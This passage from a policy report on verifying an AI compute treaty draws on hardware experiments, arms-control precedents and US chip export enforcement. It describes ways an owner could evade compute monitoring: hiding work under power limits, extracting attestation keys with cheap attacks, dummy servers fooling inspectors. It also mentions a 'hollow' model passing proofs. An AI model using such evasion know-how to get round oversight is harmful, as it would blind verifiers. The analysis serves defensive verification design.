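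Measuring how much the chips computed is harder still. Kimpson and colleagues measured Nvidia A100 chips and found a way to hide computation equal to at least 41 per cent of the machine's capacity without raising its total energy use above what the declared work could explain. Their limit on how much could be hidden was 116 per cent in the worst case. It can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a less precise number format that the chip processes faster. With the tightest restrictions they considered, including re-runs of the declared work, the limit fell to 5.9 per cent. That share of the peak capacity of A's million chips would still be enough for up to 19 forbidden runs a year.

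### Repeating the computation

The experiments on re-running work give more precise results. *ReplayAudit* (2026) tested whether an auditor could exactly repeat the fine-tuning of a language model. It used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and a form of arithmetic that always rounds the same way. All 2,100 training steps matched to the last bit. For the two smaller models, this arithmetic changed accuracy by no more than 0.011 percentage points.

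The study also found no false alarms in 15,000 clean records. Even if those records are representative, the true false-alarm rate could be up to about 0.02 per cent, which is still far lower than the rate for any of the power measurements. The auditor repeated runs of 300 steps, so the result does not show that a developer could keep 25,000 chips equally consistent for four months, through hardware failures and software changes.

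A reader and the author debated that gap in the comments on the draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. The reader objected that exact repetition requires every part of the software to behave predictably, and that any update could break it. The author replied that most inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training. *ReplayAudit* weakens the reader's objection for small fine-tuning jobs but not for the largest runs, which are the ones a treaty would limit.

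For inference, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), by the same author as the draft, uses ordinary processors to imitate the exact order in which an AI chip added its numbers. The demonstration used a model with 4 billion parameters. The paper estimates that tens to hundreds of processors, running continuously, could check enough samples to give strong assurance, however much inference the Prover does. The imitation is very slow, but a single answer to a user involves little computation. Imitating even one minute of a run on 25,000 chips would require much more.

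A Verifier can also check a model's answers without requiring an exact match. *DiFR* (2025) compares the answers with those the declared model should have given, allowing for small rounding differences. With only 300 tokens of output, it could almost perfectly distinguish the declared model from a version with its weights compressed to four bits. The provider did not have to change its software or do any extra computation. This is good evidence that B could catch A using a different model from the one it declared. The method does not show whether the same chips also did something else.

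All these methods require someone to handle A's model or data in a secure room. Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid that by letting A prove a computation's result without revealing what went into it. The working draft cites an experiment called zkLLM, in which one A100 took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model. By the draft's calculation, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a fleet of 200,000 chips. If all of them succeeded, B could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the declared inference was false.

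The time needed is therefore less of an obstacle than one would expect from the 803-second figure. But the proofs do not yet reproduce the rounding of real AI chips, and Kimpson and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which a "hollow" model passed such proofs with little computation. A valid proof may therefore not show that the heavy computation took place.

### Location by signal delay

O'Gara and colleagues describe location checks as a way for owners to show that they still have their chips. A trusted server sends the chip an unpredictable message, the chip returns a reply signed with its secret key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, and signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip over fibre takes five milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away.

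The owner can delay an answer but cannot send it before the question arrives, so A could make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. Indirect cable routes and slow equipment also add delay, which makes the possible area larger than the true distance would suggest. Only trials on real networks can show how much larger. If a check could only place a chip to within hundreds of kilometres, B might learn that the chip had left the country, but not which building it was in.

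The method also assumes that the secret key never leaves the chip. If A can extract the key, another machine at the declared address can answer B's questions while the chip runs elsewhere. B will also not send questions to a chip it does not know about.

Much shorter delays might show where data are stored. According to the working draft, a server reads its own memory in about 70 to 200 billionths of a second, while fetching data from another server takes one or two millionths. B could use the difference to check that a machine's memory is full of agreed data and has no room for a hidden model. There is no known demonstration, according to the draft, that a probe on the network can tell one server's memory from another's.

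### When the owner is the attacker

Baker and colleagues note that some security features are already common in chips because they protect customers against hackers. A cloud customer mostly worries about an outsider or a dishonest employee who has limited time with the machine, whereas in verification the possible attacker owns the building, employs the guards and can keep the machine for years.

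Two attacks published in 2025 show how much this matters for confidential computing. Battering RAM, by researchers from Belgium and Britain, defeated the memory protection of Intel and AMD server processors with a device costing about $50. TEE.fail, by a group that included researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted secret keys from newer servers with equipment costing less than $1,000. With a stolen key, the group could make an AI job appear to be protected by Nvidia's confidential computing when it was not. Both attacks needed physical access, and Intel and AMD responded that their products are not meant to withstand physical attacks of this type.

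That answer is reasonable for a company that rents computers in a guarded building, but it is a serious problem for a treaty, because A would have the necessary access every day and the equipment costs far less than a single AI chip. B could not treat an attestation from A's machines as proof without other assurance that nobody had tampered with them.

Counters on existing chips are not an easy solution. Ansari notes that manufacturers designed them for finding faults and that firmware can access them. Ansari also cites an assessment that found no working prototype of a purpose-built meter inside the chip.

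### The case for simpler devices and inspection

Hardware verification can be defended even if a commercial chip can't resist tampering by its owner. The working draft assumes that it can't, so each side gives the critical tasks to very simple devices of its own. For example, a network tap that only calculates hashes has no programs for an attacker to change.

This idea has some experimental support. The draft cites TrustGuard, a small device that checks a complex processor's work before letting any results out. Its designers tested it in simulation and built a prototype. The prototype's hardware description was 3,543 lines long, which may be short enough to prove correct mathematically. However, they did not design TrustGuard for AI chips, and it relies on one trusted device, whereas a treaty would need a separate one for each side.

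Ansari argues that tampering must be detectable, as in nuclear inspections, but need not be impossible. Suppose A tampers with the monitors on 25,000 of its million chips. If an inspector could always recognise the damage, examining about 120 randomly chosen monitors would give B a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one damaged monitor. The draft adds guards, cameras and sensors to make tampering harder.

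Sampling works well against attacks that A has to repeat on thousands of machines. It works less well if A can use one stolen key to authenticate many machines, because B may then have only one damaged device to find. B could register a separate key for each chip and reject duplicates, which would force A to attack the chips one at a time. Sampling also fails if A can tamper without leaving a mark. The draft concedes that B cannot rely on seals alone and that nobody may ever solve this problem completely against a highly capable state.

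A could also practise on copies of the devices in its own laboratories until an attack worked reliably. If something still went wrong, A could blame a malfunction. Several readers of the draft thought that frequent false alarms would make this excuse believable, and the author agrees that the two sides need a procedure for telling faults from cheating. The error rates in the experiments on power suggest that they would use it regularly.

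### Prototypes, pilots and the missing full test

Some of the components now exist in early form. Amodo Design, an engineering company, hosts AI chips fitted with current sensors, which both probe studies used. It has also begun to test network taps and ways to verifiably wipe a chip's memory. The working draft cites an automated inspector that Hausenloy and Li built on the language model Claude, which uses a chip's telemetry to assess whether the chip was training a model. The UK AI Security Institute piloted confidential safety tests with a real AI company, but the company was cooperating.

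As of late November 2026, nobody appears to have tested a complete verification system at data-centre scale against an opponent with the resources of a state. The working draft is a design, and its author wants critics to look for flaws in it before anyone builds it. Even a successful test would leave one of the Verifier's questions unanswered, because the draft does not cover data centres that B doesn't know about.

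Based on the results so far, B could rely most on rerunning samples of declared inference, where the tests found very small errors at low cost. B could use power sensors to decide where to look, but their alarms would be weak grounds for accusing A of a violation. B has the least reason to trust attestations from chips in A's possession, because attackers have already defeated similar protections with cheap equipment.

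Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and organised attempts by companies, intelligence agencies or entrants in a public contest to defeat the designs. To resemble conditions under a treaty, such a trial would have to give the attackers their own data centre, months to prepare and control over who enters the building.

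## What arms control shows about inspectors and instruments

No state has yet been subject to a verification system for AI, but several have tried to cheat on nuclear and biological weapons treaties. Their attempts offer some evidence on whether human inspection scales and how much of inspectors' work instruments can take over. Verification has nearly always combined inspectors and instruments, and the worst failures happened at sites where inspectors had no right to go and no instruments were allowed.

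### The IAEA's inspectors in numbers

The IAEA runs the largest international inspection system, which covers nuclear material in about 190 states. Its inspection department has a core group of over 275 inspectors, according to an IAEA booklet. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives a higher number, perhaps because it includes staff who inspect less often.

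The table compares the IAEA's figures for 2019 with the latest available. The number of sites for 2025 comes from El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, and the other 2025 figures come from Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The remaining figures come from the IAEA's summaries for 2022 and 2023.

| | 2019 | Latest figure |
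|---|---|---|
| Safeguards staff | 862, with consultants | 858 (2022) |
| Facilities and other locations | 1,314 (in 2018) | over 1,400 (2025) |
| Inspections and other visits | 2,953 | nearly 3,000 (2025) |
| Days in the field | 13,140 | 14,302 (2023) |
| Seals verified | 25,900 | over 24,000 (2025) |
| Surveillance cameras | 1,425 | nearly 1,400 (2025) |
| Facilities monitored remotely | 140 | 165 (2023) |
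| Satellite images bought | 1,951 | over 2,800 (2025) |

Each inspector therefore covers about five sites, or four if there are 350 inspectors. This average overstates the workload, because many of the sites hold very little material. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) cites an IAEA article that counts only 700 facilities, or about 2.5 per inspector. Mauricio Baker, who later led the RAND study of AI verification, puts the 2022 verification budget at about $150 million. Extra contributions added about a sixth to that, bringing the total to about $130,000 a year for each site.

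At the IAEA's ratios, State B would need between 8 and 16 inspectors for State A's 40 data centres. But a full inventory of a large nuclear facility can take up to 10 inspectors one to two weeks. If every data centre needed 10 inspectors for two weeks each year, B would need 5,600 inspector-days a year, or about 108 inspectors at the IAEA's average of 52 field days each. This is still far fewer than the 1,000 inspectors B would need to examine each of A's million chips once a year.

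The IAEA has also handled a growing workload without hiring many more people. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* quotes the head of safeguards as saying that the amount of material had grown by 24 per cent since 2010. Staff numbers barely changed between 2019 and 2022, while the number of facilities under remote monitoring rose. This suggests that instruments did some of the extra work, although the agency may also have checked some places less thoroughly.

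### What makes that ratio workable

Uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and radioactive. According to Baker, inspectors rely mostly on simple methods such as counting containers and tipping them to judge their weight. They measure many containers roughly to catch a state that empties a few, and a small random sample precisely to catch one that takes a little from each. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting diversion of the most sensitive material.

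B could divide its work on AI chips in much the same way, using power meters to check all the chips roughly and re-runs to check a few workloads precisely.

Seals and cameras save the most labour. Once inspectors have measured a container and sealed it, they only need to confirm at the next visit that the seal is intact, because the earlier measurement is then still valid. Data centres would not need an unusual number of seals. With 32 chips to a rack, A has about 31,000 racks, and the IAEA already verifies over 24,000 seals a year.

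However, a seal does less for a chip than for a container of plutonium, which doesn't change while it is sealed. A chip in a sealed rack can start a forbidden training run within hours. The seal would protect the chip and any monitoring device from tampering, but B would still depend on the device to learn what the chip had computed. Engineers would also have to break seals whenever a chip failed.

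Nuclear inspectors can plan their visits around a state's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough material for a weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency sets that amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. It inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. Baker notes that critics consider the quantities up to eight times too high and the intervals outdated because modern centrifuges work faster. Comparisons with AI therefore make the nuclear timetable look more certain than it is.

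### Missile treaties: satellites first, then inspectors

The first agreements to limit American and Soviet long-range missiles, in 1972, had no inspections because the Soviet side feared espionage. Instead, each state monitored the other with satellites and other remote sensors, and both promised not to interfere with this monitoring.

Three later treaties added inspections: the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned intermediate-range missiles, START I of 1991 and New START of 2010. Each side declared where its missiles were, and the other could visit between 10 and 28 times a year, depending on the treaty. The inspectors went only to declared sites, and each state relied on its own satellites, and presumably its spies, to find any undeclared ones.

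Russia's full declaration made even a few visits useful. Russia reported the number of missiles at each base, so one visit could expose a lie. If it had reported only a total, the United States would have needed to find most of the bases to disprove it.

Under New START, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile without learning how the weapons worked. The host opened the front of the missile and put a soft cover over the warheads to hide their design. Baker gives this as evidence that rival states will let inspectors stand very close to secrets if both sides have agreed on what stays covered.

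Telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight, helped each side check how many warheads a new missile could carry. START I required each side to share its telemetry and banned most encryption of the signals, with up to 11 exceptions a year. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, thought telemetry was no longer needed. It stayed in the treaty partly because some senators remembered it as central to the success of START I. A method's inclusion in a treaty is therefore weak evidence that it works.

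Permanent inspectors were less successful. Teams of 30 people lived near a few missile factories and checked everything leaving them that was large enough to contain a banned missile. New START dropped these teams, reportedly because they cost a lot and contributed little.

The different precedents lead to very different staffing for A's data centres:

| Precedent | What B would need for 40 data centres |
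|---|---|
| IAEA average | 8 to 16 inspectors |
| IAEA inventory of a large facility | up to 108 inspectors |
| Missile treaty quotas | 10 to 28 visits a year |
| Permanent teams at missile factories | 1,200 people |

If B chose the site of each visit at random, 10 visits a year would give it a 22 per cent chance of reaching any particular data centre, and 28 would give it a 51 per cent chance. Those odds could deter A from a violation that a visitor would notice, such as unapproved cabling. They would not help against a forbidden run that looked the same as permitted work.

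Neither side appears to have tried to keep far more long-range weapons than the treaties allowed. The only serious accusation of secret cheating under the three later treaties concerned a Russian missile that violated the INF Treaty. Baker thinks American monitoring was probably adequate, because Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles five years after the first accusation. But the United States made that accusation about five years after Russia began developing the missile. That delay may be tolerable for missiles, which a state has to build one by one, but a forbidden training run at one of A's average data centres would take 116 days.

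Political trouble also interrupted New START inspections. The United States and Russia suspended them during the COVID-19 pandemic, while the IAEA continued its own. Russia later suspended its participation in the treaty during its invasion of Ukraine.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while IAEA inspectors were regularly visiting the country. Part of the secret programme operated in buildings next to the ones they inspected. Under the standard agreement at the time, the inspectors verified the material Iraq had declared and had very limited means of investigating anything else. Other governments learned how far Iraq had got only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991.

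This failure was due more to the rules than to any lack of skill among the inspectors. Baker found no case in which a state had tried to divert enough material for a weapon from a facility covered by these agreements. Iraq planned to do so after it invaded Kuwait, but dropped the plan when bombing destroyed other equipment it needed. Four states (Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria) built secret facilities instead. They chose the route with the lowest chance of detection, as the weakest-link rule predicts.

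Iraq also reflects badly on intelligence agencies, which negotiators had expected to find and report hidden facilities. Negotiators left these facilities out of the standard agreement partly for that reason, and partly because they considered wider access politically unacceptable and thought the IAEA had no good way to search for hidden sites.

After 1991, governments drew up the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit a much wider range of places at short notice. Each state has to ratify it separately, so adoption has been slow and incomplete. An AI treaty that covered only declared data centres would probably be just as hard to extend later, which is a good reason to include challenge inspections from the start.

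Even with the new rights, the agency cannot easily rule out hidden sites. According to El Balad, 138 states had the protocol in force in 2025. The agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them, but it was still evaluating whether the other 63 had anything undeclared. Most of its visits still go to known sites. World Nuclear News reports that only 183 of its 3,011 visits in 2018, about 6 per cent, used the short-notice right of access.

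### Iran's undeclared sites

Inspectors investigated Iran's first two secret facilities because of outside information. An Iranian opposition group usually gets credit for revealing them, although Baker finds it plausible that American intelligence had already told the IAEA. Iran declared a third site, the Fordow enrichment plant, shortly before Western governments made it public. It reportedly did so because it had learned that Western intelligence agencies knew about the plant.

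Baker finds the same pattern elsewhere. The IAEA has investigated secret nuclear facilities in four states. In Iran, Syria and North Korea, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had special powers from the UN Security Council after the war. The agency's routine methods have never led it to such a facility first.

Inspectors were still essential after intelligence agencies gave tips, because an agency can be wrong or have a motive to deceive, and other states may not believe it. Inspectors wiped surfaces at three suspected sites in Iran and found man-made uranium particles at all three. Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities* explains that laboratories can determine the level of enrichment from a particle smaller than a speck of dust. The IAEA concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear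 material and activities at the three sites, but it could not determine whether the material was still outside its supervision.

Since the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025, the problem in Iran has been access to known sites. JNS's *IAEA* reports that Iran kept inspectors out of the bombed facilities, so the IAEA could not determine the size or location of the uranium stockpile. Before the attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, possibly enough for about ten weapons by the agency's measure. The agency aims to detect the diversion of one weapon's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, as it reminded Iran in a letter that July (IAEA 2025), but a year after the attacks it still did not know where the uranium was.

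An interim peace accord in June 2026 was supposed to let the inspectors return. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reports that they would first check whether their old seals were intact and whether any material was missing. The seals may preserve some evidence from the period when nobody could visit, but they could not stop anyone from removing the uranium. Cameras, seals and network taps all depend on the host's cooperation as much as inspectors do.

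### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Some of the strongest evidence for the value of human sources comes from the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 with no inspectors or instruments. The Soviet Union joined the treaty while secretly expanding its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian research on vaccines and medicines. The whole programme probably employed tens of thousands of people.

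In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat. American officials suspected a weapons laboratory, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave them no right to visit the city to investigate.

The programme stayed secret until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, the organisation's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992 and confirmed and added to what Pasechnik had said. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme the same year. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but only people who had worked inside could convincingly explain what happened there.

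The delay is discouraging for a Verifier. Suppose that 30,000 people worked on the programme for 16 years before the first important defection, and that the chance of such a defection by then was 50 per cent. Each person's chance of revealing the programme would have been about 0.00014 per cent a year, a third of the lowest rate that Grimes estimated for other secrets. If only 1,000 people understood the purpose of the work, the rate would be about 0.004 per cent. Even at that higher rate, a secret AI project with 287 people would have only about a 1 per cent chance of exposure in a year.

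Soviet scientists could rarely travel abroad, and the convention gave them nobody to report to, so protected visits to a Verifier's building might lead to a much higher rate of reporting. But a closed state could restrict its AI researchers in similar ways, and the Soviet programme shows that such restrictions can work for a long time.

### How much the record supports optimism about AI

Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest widely used verification system for each of three purposes: stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, limiting American and Russian missiles, and banning nuclear tests. Verifying the test ban relies almost entirely on instruments. An international network of about 300 sensor stations monitors vibrations and airborne particles, and it detected all six of North Korea's known tests without anyone entering the country.

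This record is encouraging, but Baker counts only a few serious attempts to violate agreements under the strongest systems. A system that caught just half of all violations would still have a one in four chance of catching two out of two. The systems may have deterred states from making more attempts, but the record would look the same if other violations had never been discovered.

For AI, Baker concludes that the foreseeable problems could become no worse than those nuclear negotiators have managed, if states prepare. They would need private, secure and affordable methods of checking AI chips, and a limited verification system that they could expand quickly when governments became more willing. Baker did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI, which an AI treaty would regulate.

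There are good precedents for the second kind of preparation. The IAEA began with research reactors and later covered all declared nuclear facilities. The superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range ones. Two states could likewise start with visits to a few commercial data centres and add monitoring devices later.

The first kind of preparation includes solving many of the open technical problems. Baker acknowledges that nuclear arms control has no obvious counterpart to checking which software ran on a computer. The treaties show that rivals will reveal the locations of sensitive sites and admit inspectors, but they provide no evidence that the necessary chips or monitoring devices will work.

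The same gap affects Baker's estimate of the inspectors' workload. Baker calculates that in a world with 2.5 billion AI chips, inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a serious violation. The IAEA checks about 165,000 seals and other items a year. On this estimate, inspection looks manageable even after enormous growth in the number of chips, but only if examining a chip reveals what it has done.

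### Where the nuclear analogy fails

AI is in some ways easier for a Verifier to monitor than nuclear material. Large data centres are easy to see, and AI chips have a more concentrated supply chain than uranium and nuclear equipment. The nuclear precedents therefore apply well to verifying where the chips are, and inspectors could do much of that checking.

Arms control methods work much less well for verifying what chips did, because computation leaves no residue for an inspector to sample. If country A shut out country B's inspectors for a month, they could count the chips when they returned, but the count wouldn't show what the chips had computed in the meantime. To learn that, B would need a record that had continued through the inspectors' absence, or a witness willing to talk. The IAEA, by contrast, still has a chance of finding and measuring Iran's uranium.

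Confidentiality is also harder to protect in AI inspections. The IAEA reported in 1998 that it knew of no substantiated case in which confidential safeguards information had leaked. But nuclear inspectors can measure uranium without learning how a centrifuge works, whereas checking an AI model means examining the secrets themselves. The same data centre may also hold an AI company's model, a bank's customer records and an intelligence agency's files. A soft cover was enough to hide a warhead's design, but a data centre would need a sealed computer that reveals only the result of the check and that both states trust.

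The IAEA also does most of its work in states without nuclear weapons. In the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, its conclusions cover only selected facilities. An AI agreement between the United States and China would require both to accept at home the kind of inspection they mostly expect of others. The missile treaties are a better guide in this respect, because two rivals accepted equal duties, though either could stop cooperating if relations became bad enough.

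Better algorithms would weaken the nuclear comparison further. If they cut the computing required for a dangerous model to a hundredth, A could train it in 116 days on 250 chips instead of 25,000. The chips would fit in an ordinary building, and B's search would be more like finding a Soviet weapons laboratory than finding an enrichment plant.

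## What oversight now in use shows

Governments already try to find out where AI chips are and what AI companies are doing. The closest working system to treaty verification is US export controls, which bar companies from selling the most advanced AI chips to China without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, relies mainly on people to enforce these controls.

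### Officers, visits and paperwork

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies on end-use checks, in which an official visits a foreign buyer to see whether the buyer is genuine and the goods are where they should be. Its *Annual Report to Congress* records 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment. The checks covered every kind of controlled product, not just AI chips.

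A small number of officers based at American embassies and consulates made about 88 per cent of these visits. Axios (2025) reported in June 2025 that BIS had 12 such officers, while the findings of a bill on Congress.wiki give 11. A few months earlier, Axios (2025) described a letter from an advocacy group that cited reports of only two for all of China. With 12 officers, each would have made about 135 checks in the year. Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the bureau had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65. At that pace, 65 officials could make nearly 9,000 checks a year.

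More officers would not fix the problems that government auditors found. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) examined checks related to Russia and Belarus in 2022 and 2023. Specialists in Washington chose which shipments to check by searching millions of records by hand. One looked back 12 months and another up to five years. Most of those interviewed did not know about or use the document that set their priorities. Of the 157 files the auditors reviewed, 111 lacked supporting documents. BIS was supposed to put buyers on a watch list within days of an inconclusive check, but one entry took 706 days.

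These failures happened in office work before and after the visits, so better software could help without any change to the chips. The auditors had reported similar problems in 2020. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan, although its funded positions had risen from 403 to 585 between 2013 and 2024.

According to the Inspector General, BIS checks less than 1 per cent of exported items each year. This suggests that human checking scales poorly for exports, but it is weaker evidence about a treaty, because BIS must choose among millions of shipments to buyers around the world, whereas State B in the running example would have 40 declared data centres to visit. A dozen officers made roughly 1,600 visits in 2025, which would be enough to visit each data centre 40 times a year. A thorough inspection of a data centre would take longer than many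 of those visits, but B could make far fewer.

The results of the checks are more worrying for B. Of the 676 visits in the audit, 544 had a favourable result and 38 an unfavourable one. In the other 94 (14 per cent), the officer could not complete the check, for example because the buyer did not cooperate or nobody could find the business.

### What smugglers have got past

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long denied that anyone was diverting its most advanced chips to China. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he acknowledged for the first time in public that people had smuggled computers containing Nvidia chips into the country, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said Nvidia followed the export rules but could not control the whole supply chain. He attributed the problem to "our customers' customers' customer", according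 to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

The largest criminal case concerns servers made by the American company Super Micro. In March 2026, prosecutors accused three people, including a company co-founder, of conspiring to export $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. At $30,000 per chip, $2.5 billion would buy at most 83,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks. A June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee lists cases involving $160 million of chips and $510 million of servers, though these sums may overlap with the sum in the Super Micro case.

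*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains what an on-site check can establish. The company sends its inventory in advance, and inspectors compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the records. If they match, the building holds the right number of apparently genuine chips. The check does not show what the chips compute or who uses them, and it is much less informative if inspectors lack a reliable record of what should be there.

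In the Super Micro case, the accused allegedly sent the real servers to China, then deceived inspectors by putting the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers on dummy servers that did not work. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to verify who their guides are, look for tampered labels and test whether the machines run. Inspectors could also ask for an attestation, which a dummy cannot sign, although a stolen key would weaken that evidence.

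Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows what can happen when a customer resists inspection. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that C4ADS, a nonprofit research group, linked the company to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases. Huang had said that Nvidia had counted all its chips there, but at the hearing he said that Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look into some of them, and that Nvidia had stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling. He learned of an American investigation in 2024, and the Justice Department was still investigating in December 2026. State A could have completed several forbidden training runs in that time.

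### Ten methods that could be ready within a year

Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that could be in place within about a year and would enforce the controls better. They rated how mature each method is and how hard it would be to evade. The column on who or what does the checking is not theirs.

| Method | What it checks | Who or what does the checking | Maturity | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
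| Export documents | Location | People, with records | Relatively established | Low |
| On-site inspections | Location | People | Established | High |
| Fixed video cameras | Location | People, with cameras | Relatively established | Medium |
| Live video tours directed by an auditor | Location | People, with a camera | Relatively established | Medium |
| Random requests to return a chip | Location | People | Novel | High |
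| Signal delay | Location | The chip and remote servers | Novel | High |
| Stricter customer checks | Buyer | People, with databases | Established | Medium |
| Audits of customer checks | Buyer | People | Relatively established | Medium |
| Comparing declared use with the buyer's business | Use | People, with records | Relatively established | Low |
| Audits of computing supplied by cloud companies | Use | People, with usage logs | Novel | Medium |

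People do most of the checking in nine of the ten methods, including two of the three with a high rating. But those three only check location, and the two methods that check use have lower ratings. The ratings are judgements, not test results, and the high rating for inspections looks generous given the dummy servers.

Random return requests would let BIS check for missing chips without travelling to every site. BIS would pick serial numbers from a registry and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy or trade office. If a company had secretly sold 5 per cent of its 25,000 chips, 59 random requests would give BIS a 95 per cent chance of asking for at least one missing chip.

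Avellar and Grunewald expect the burden to be small because data centres already replace faulty chips. They cite a replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year from an American supercomputing centre. At that rate, the company would replace about 113 chips a year anyway, and 59 requests would increase that number by about half. For a company with ten times as many chips, 59 requests would increase it by only about 5 per cent. State B could use the same method to check that State A still had its declared chips.

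Checking chips' locations by signal delay would cost little compared with the work of officials. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of less than $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers that send the test messages. The enforcement unit at BIS had a budget of $122 million in 2026. However, the method works only when a chip is switched on and connected, so it cannot find one stored in a warehouse or being shipped.

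For use, the most informative method is an audit of the computing that each customer buys from a cloud company. The company would calculate it as

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips.

A run on 25,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, uses 10^26 FLOP if the chips work at 40 per cent of peak for 116 days. If the cloud company cannot measure utilisation and assumes 30 per cent, it calculates 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the run appears to be below the limit. A customer could also divide the work between two cloud companies, which would then have to share their records to calculate the total.

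Avellar and Grunewald hope to make up for the shortage of officials by letting BIS accredit private auditors, although no such accreditation exists yet. This is a reasonable answer within one legal system, but rival states would also have to agree on whose auditors to trust, which is a harder problem.

### Location software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, a location product now in use, came out in 2025 and has been generally available since May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The customer installs an open-source program on its servers, and the program reads data from the chips and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. On the two newest generations of chips, the software can also use attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine.

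The software was optional at first. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs doubted that it would do much against smuggling because operators could decline to use it. In November 2026, Nvidia reportedly began requiring it of cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status. On 30 November, just before Huang's appearances in Congress, the company announced the same requirement for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

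Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips, which is less than 3 per cent of the 3.76 million data-centre processors it shipped in 2023 alone. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will also keep making physical inspections and has not disclosed any penalties. TecnoAndroid found no timetable. Even full coverage would miss remote use from abroad, since a Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia without moving it. New Commerce Department rules, in force since 19 November, address remote access separately.

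The Chip Security Act would legally require such measures. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that a House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, writes that the last congressional leader whose consent it needed agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill. That makes it likely to pass, but as of early December 2026 it is not law.

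The act leaves open whether people or devices should do the checking. Within a year, the Commerce Department would have to require some mechanism for detecting diversion. The committee's version accepts software, hardware or regular on-site audits, and does not require location tracking or remote shutdown. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so an owner could prepare for them. Rehman has no legal training, but the dummy servers show why the objection matters.

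The industry's statements about feasibility also warrant some caution. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

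### China's questions about backdoors

Location checks have already caused a dispute between the United States and China, the two countries that an AI treaty would most need to include. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips.

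Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later, the company said that the chips had no "kill switches" for disabling them remotely without the user's consent, and that nobody should require such switches, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). In line with this policy, Fleet Intelligence can report on a chip but cannot turn it off.

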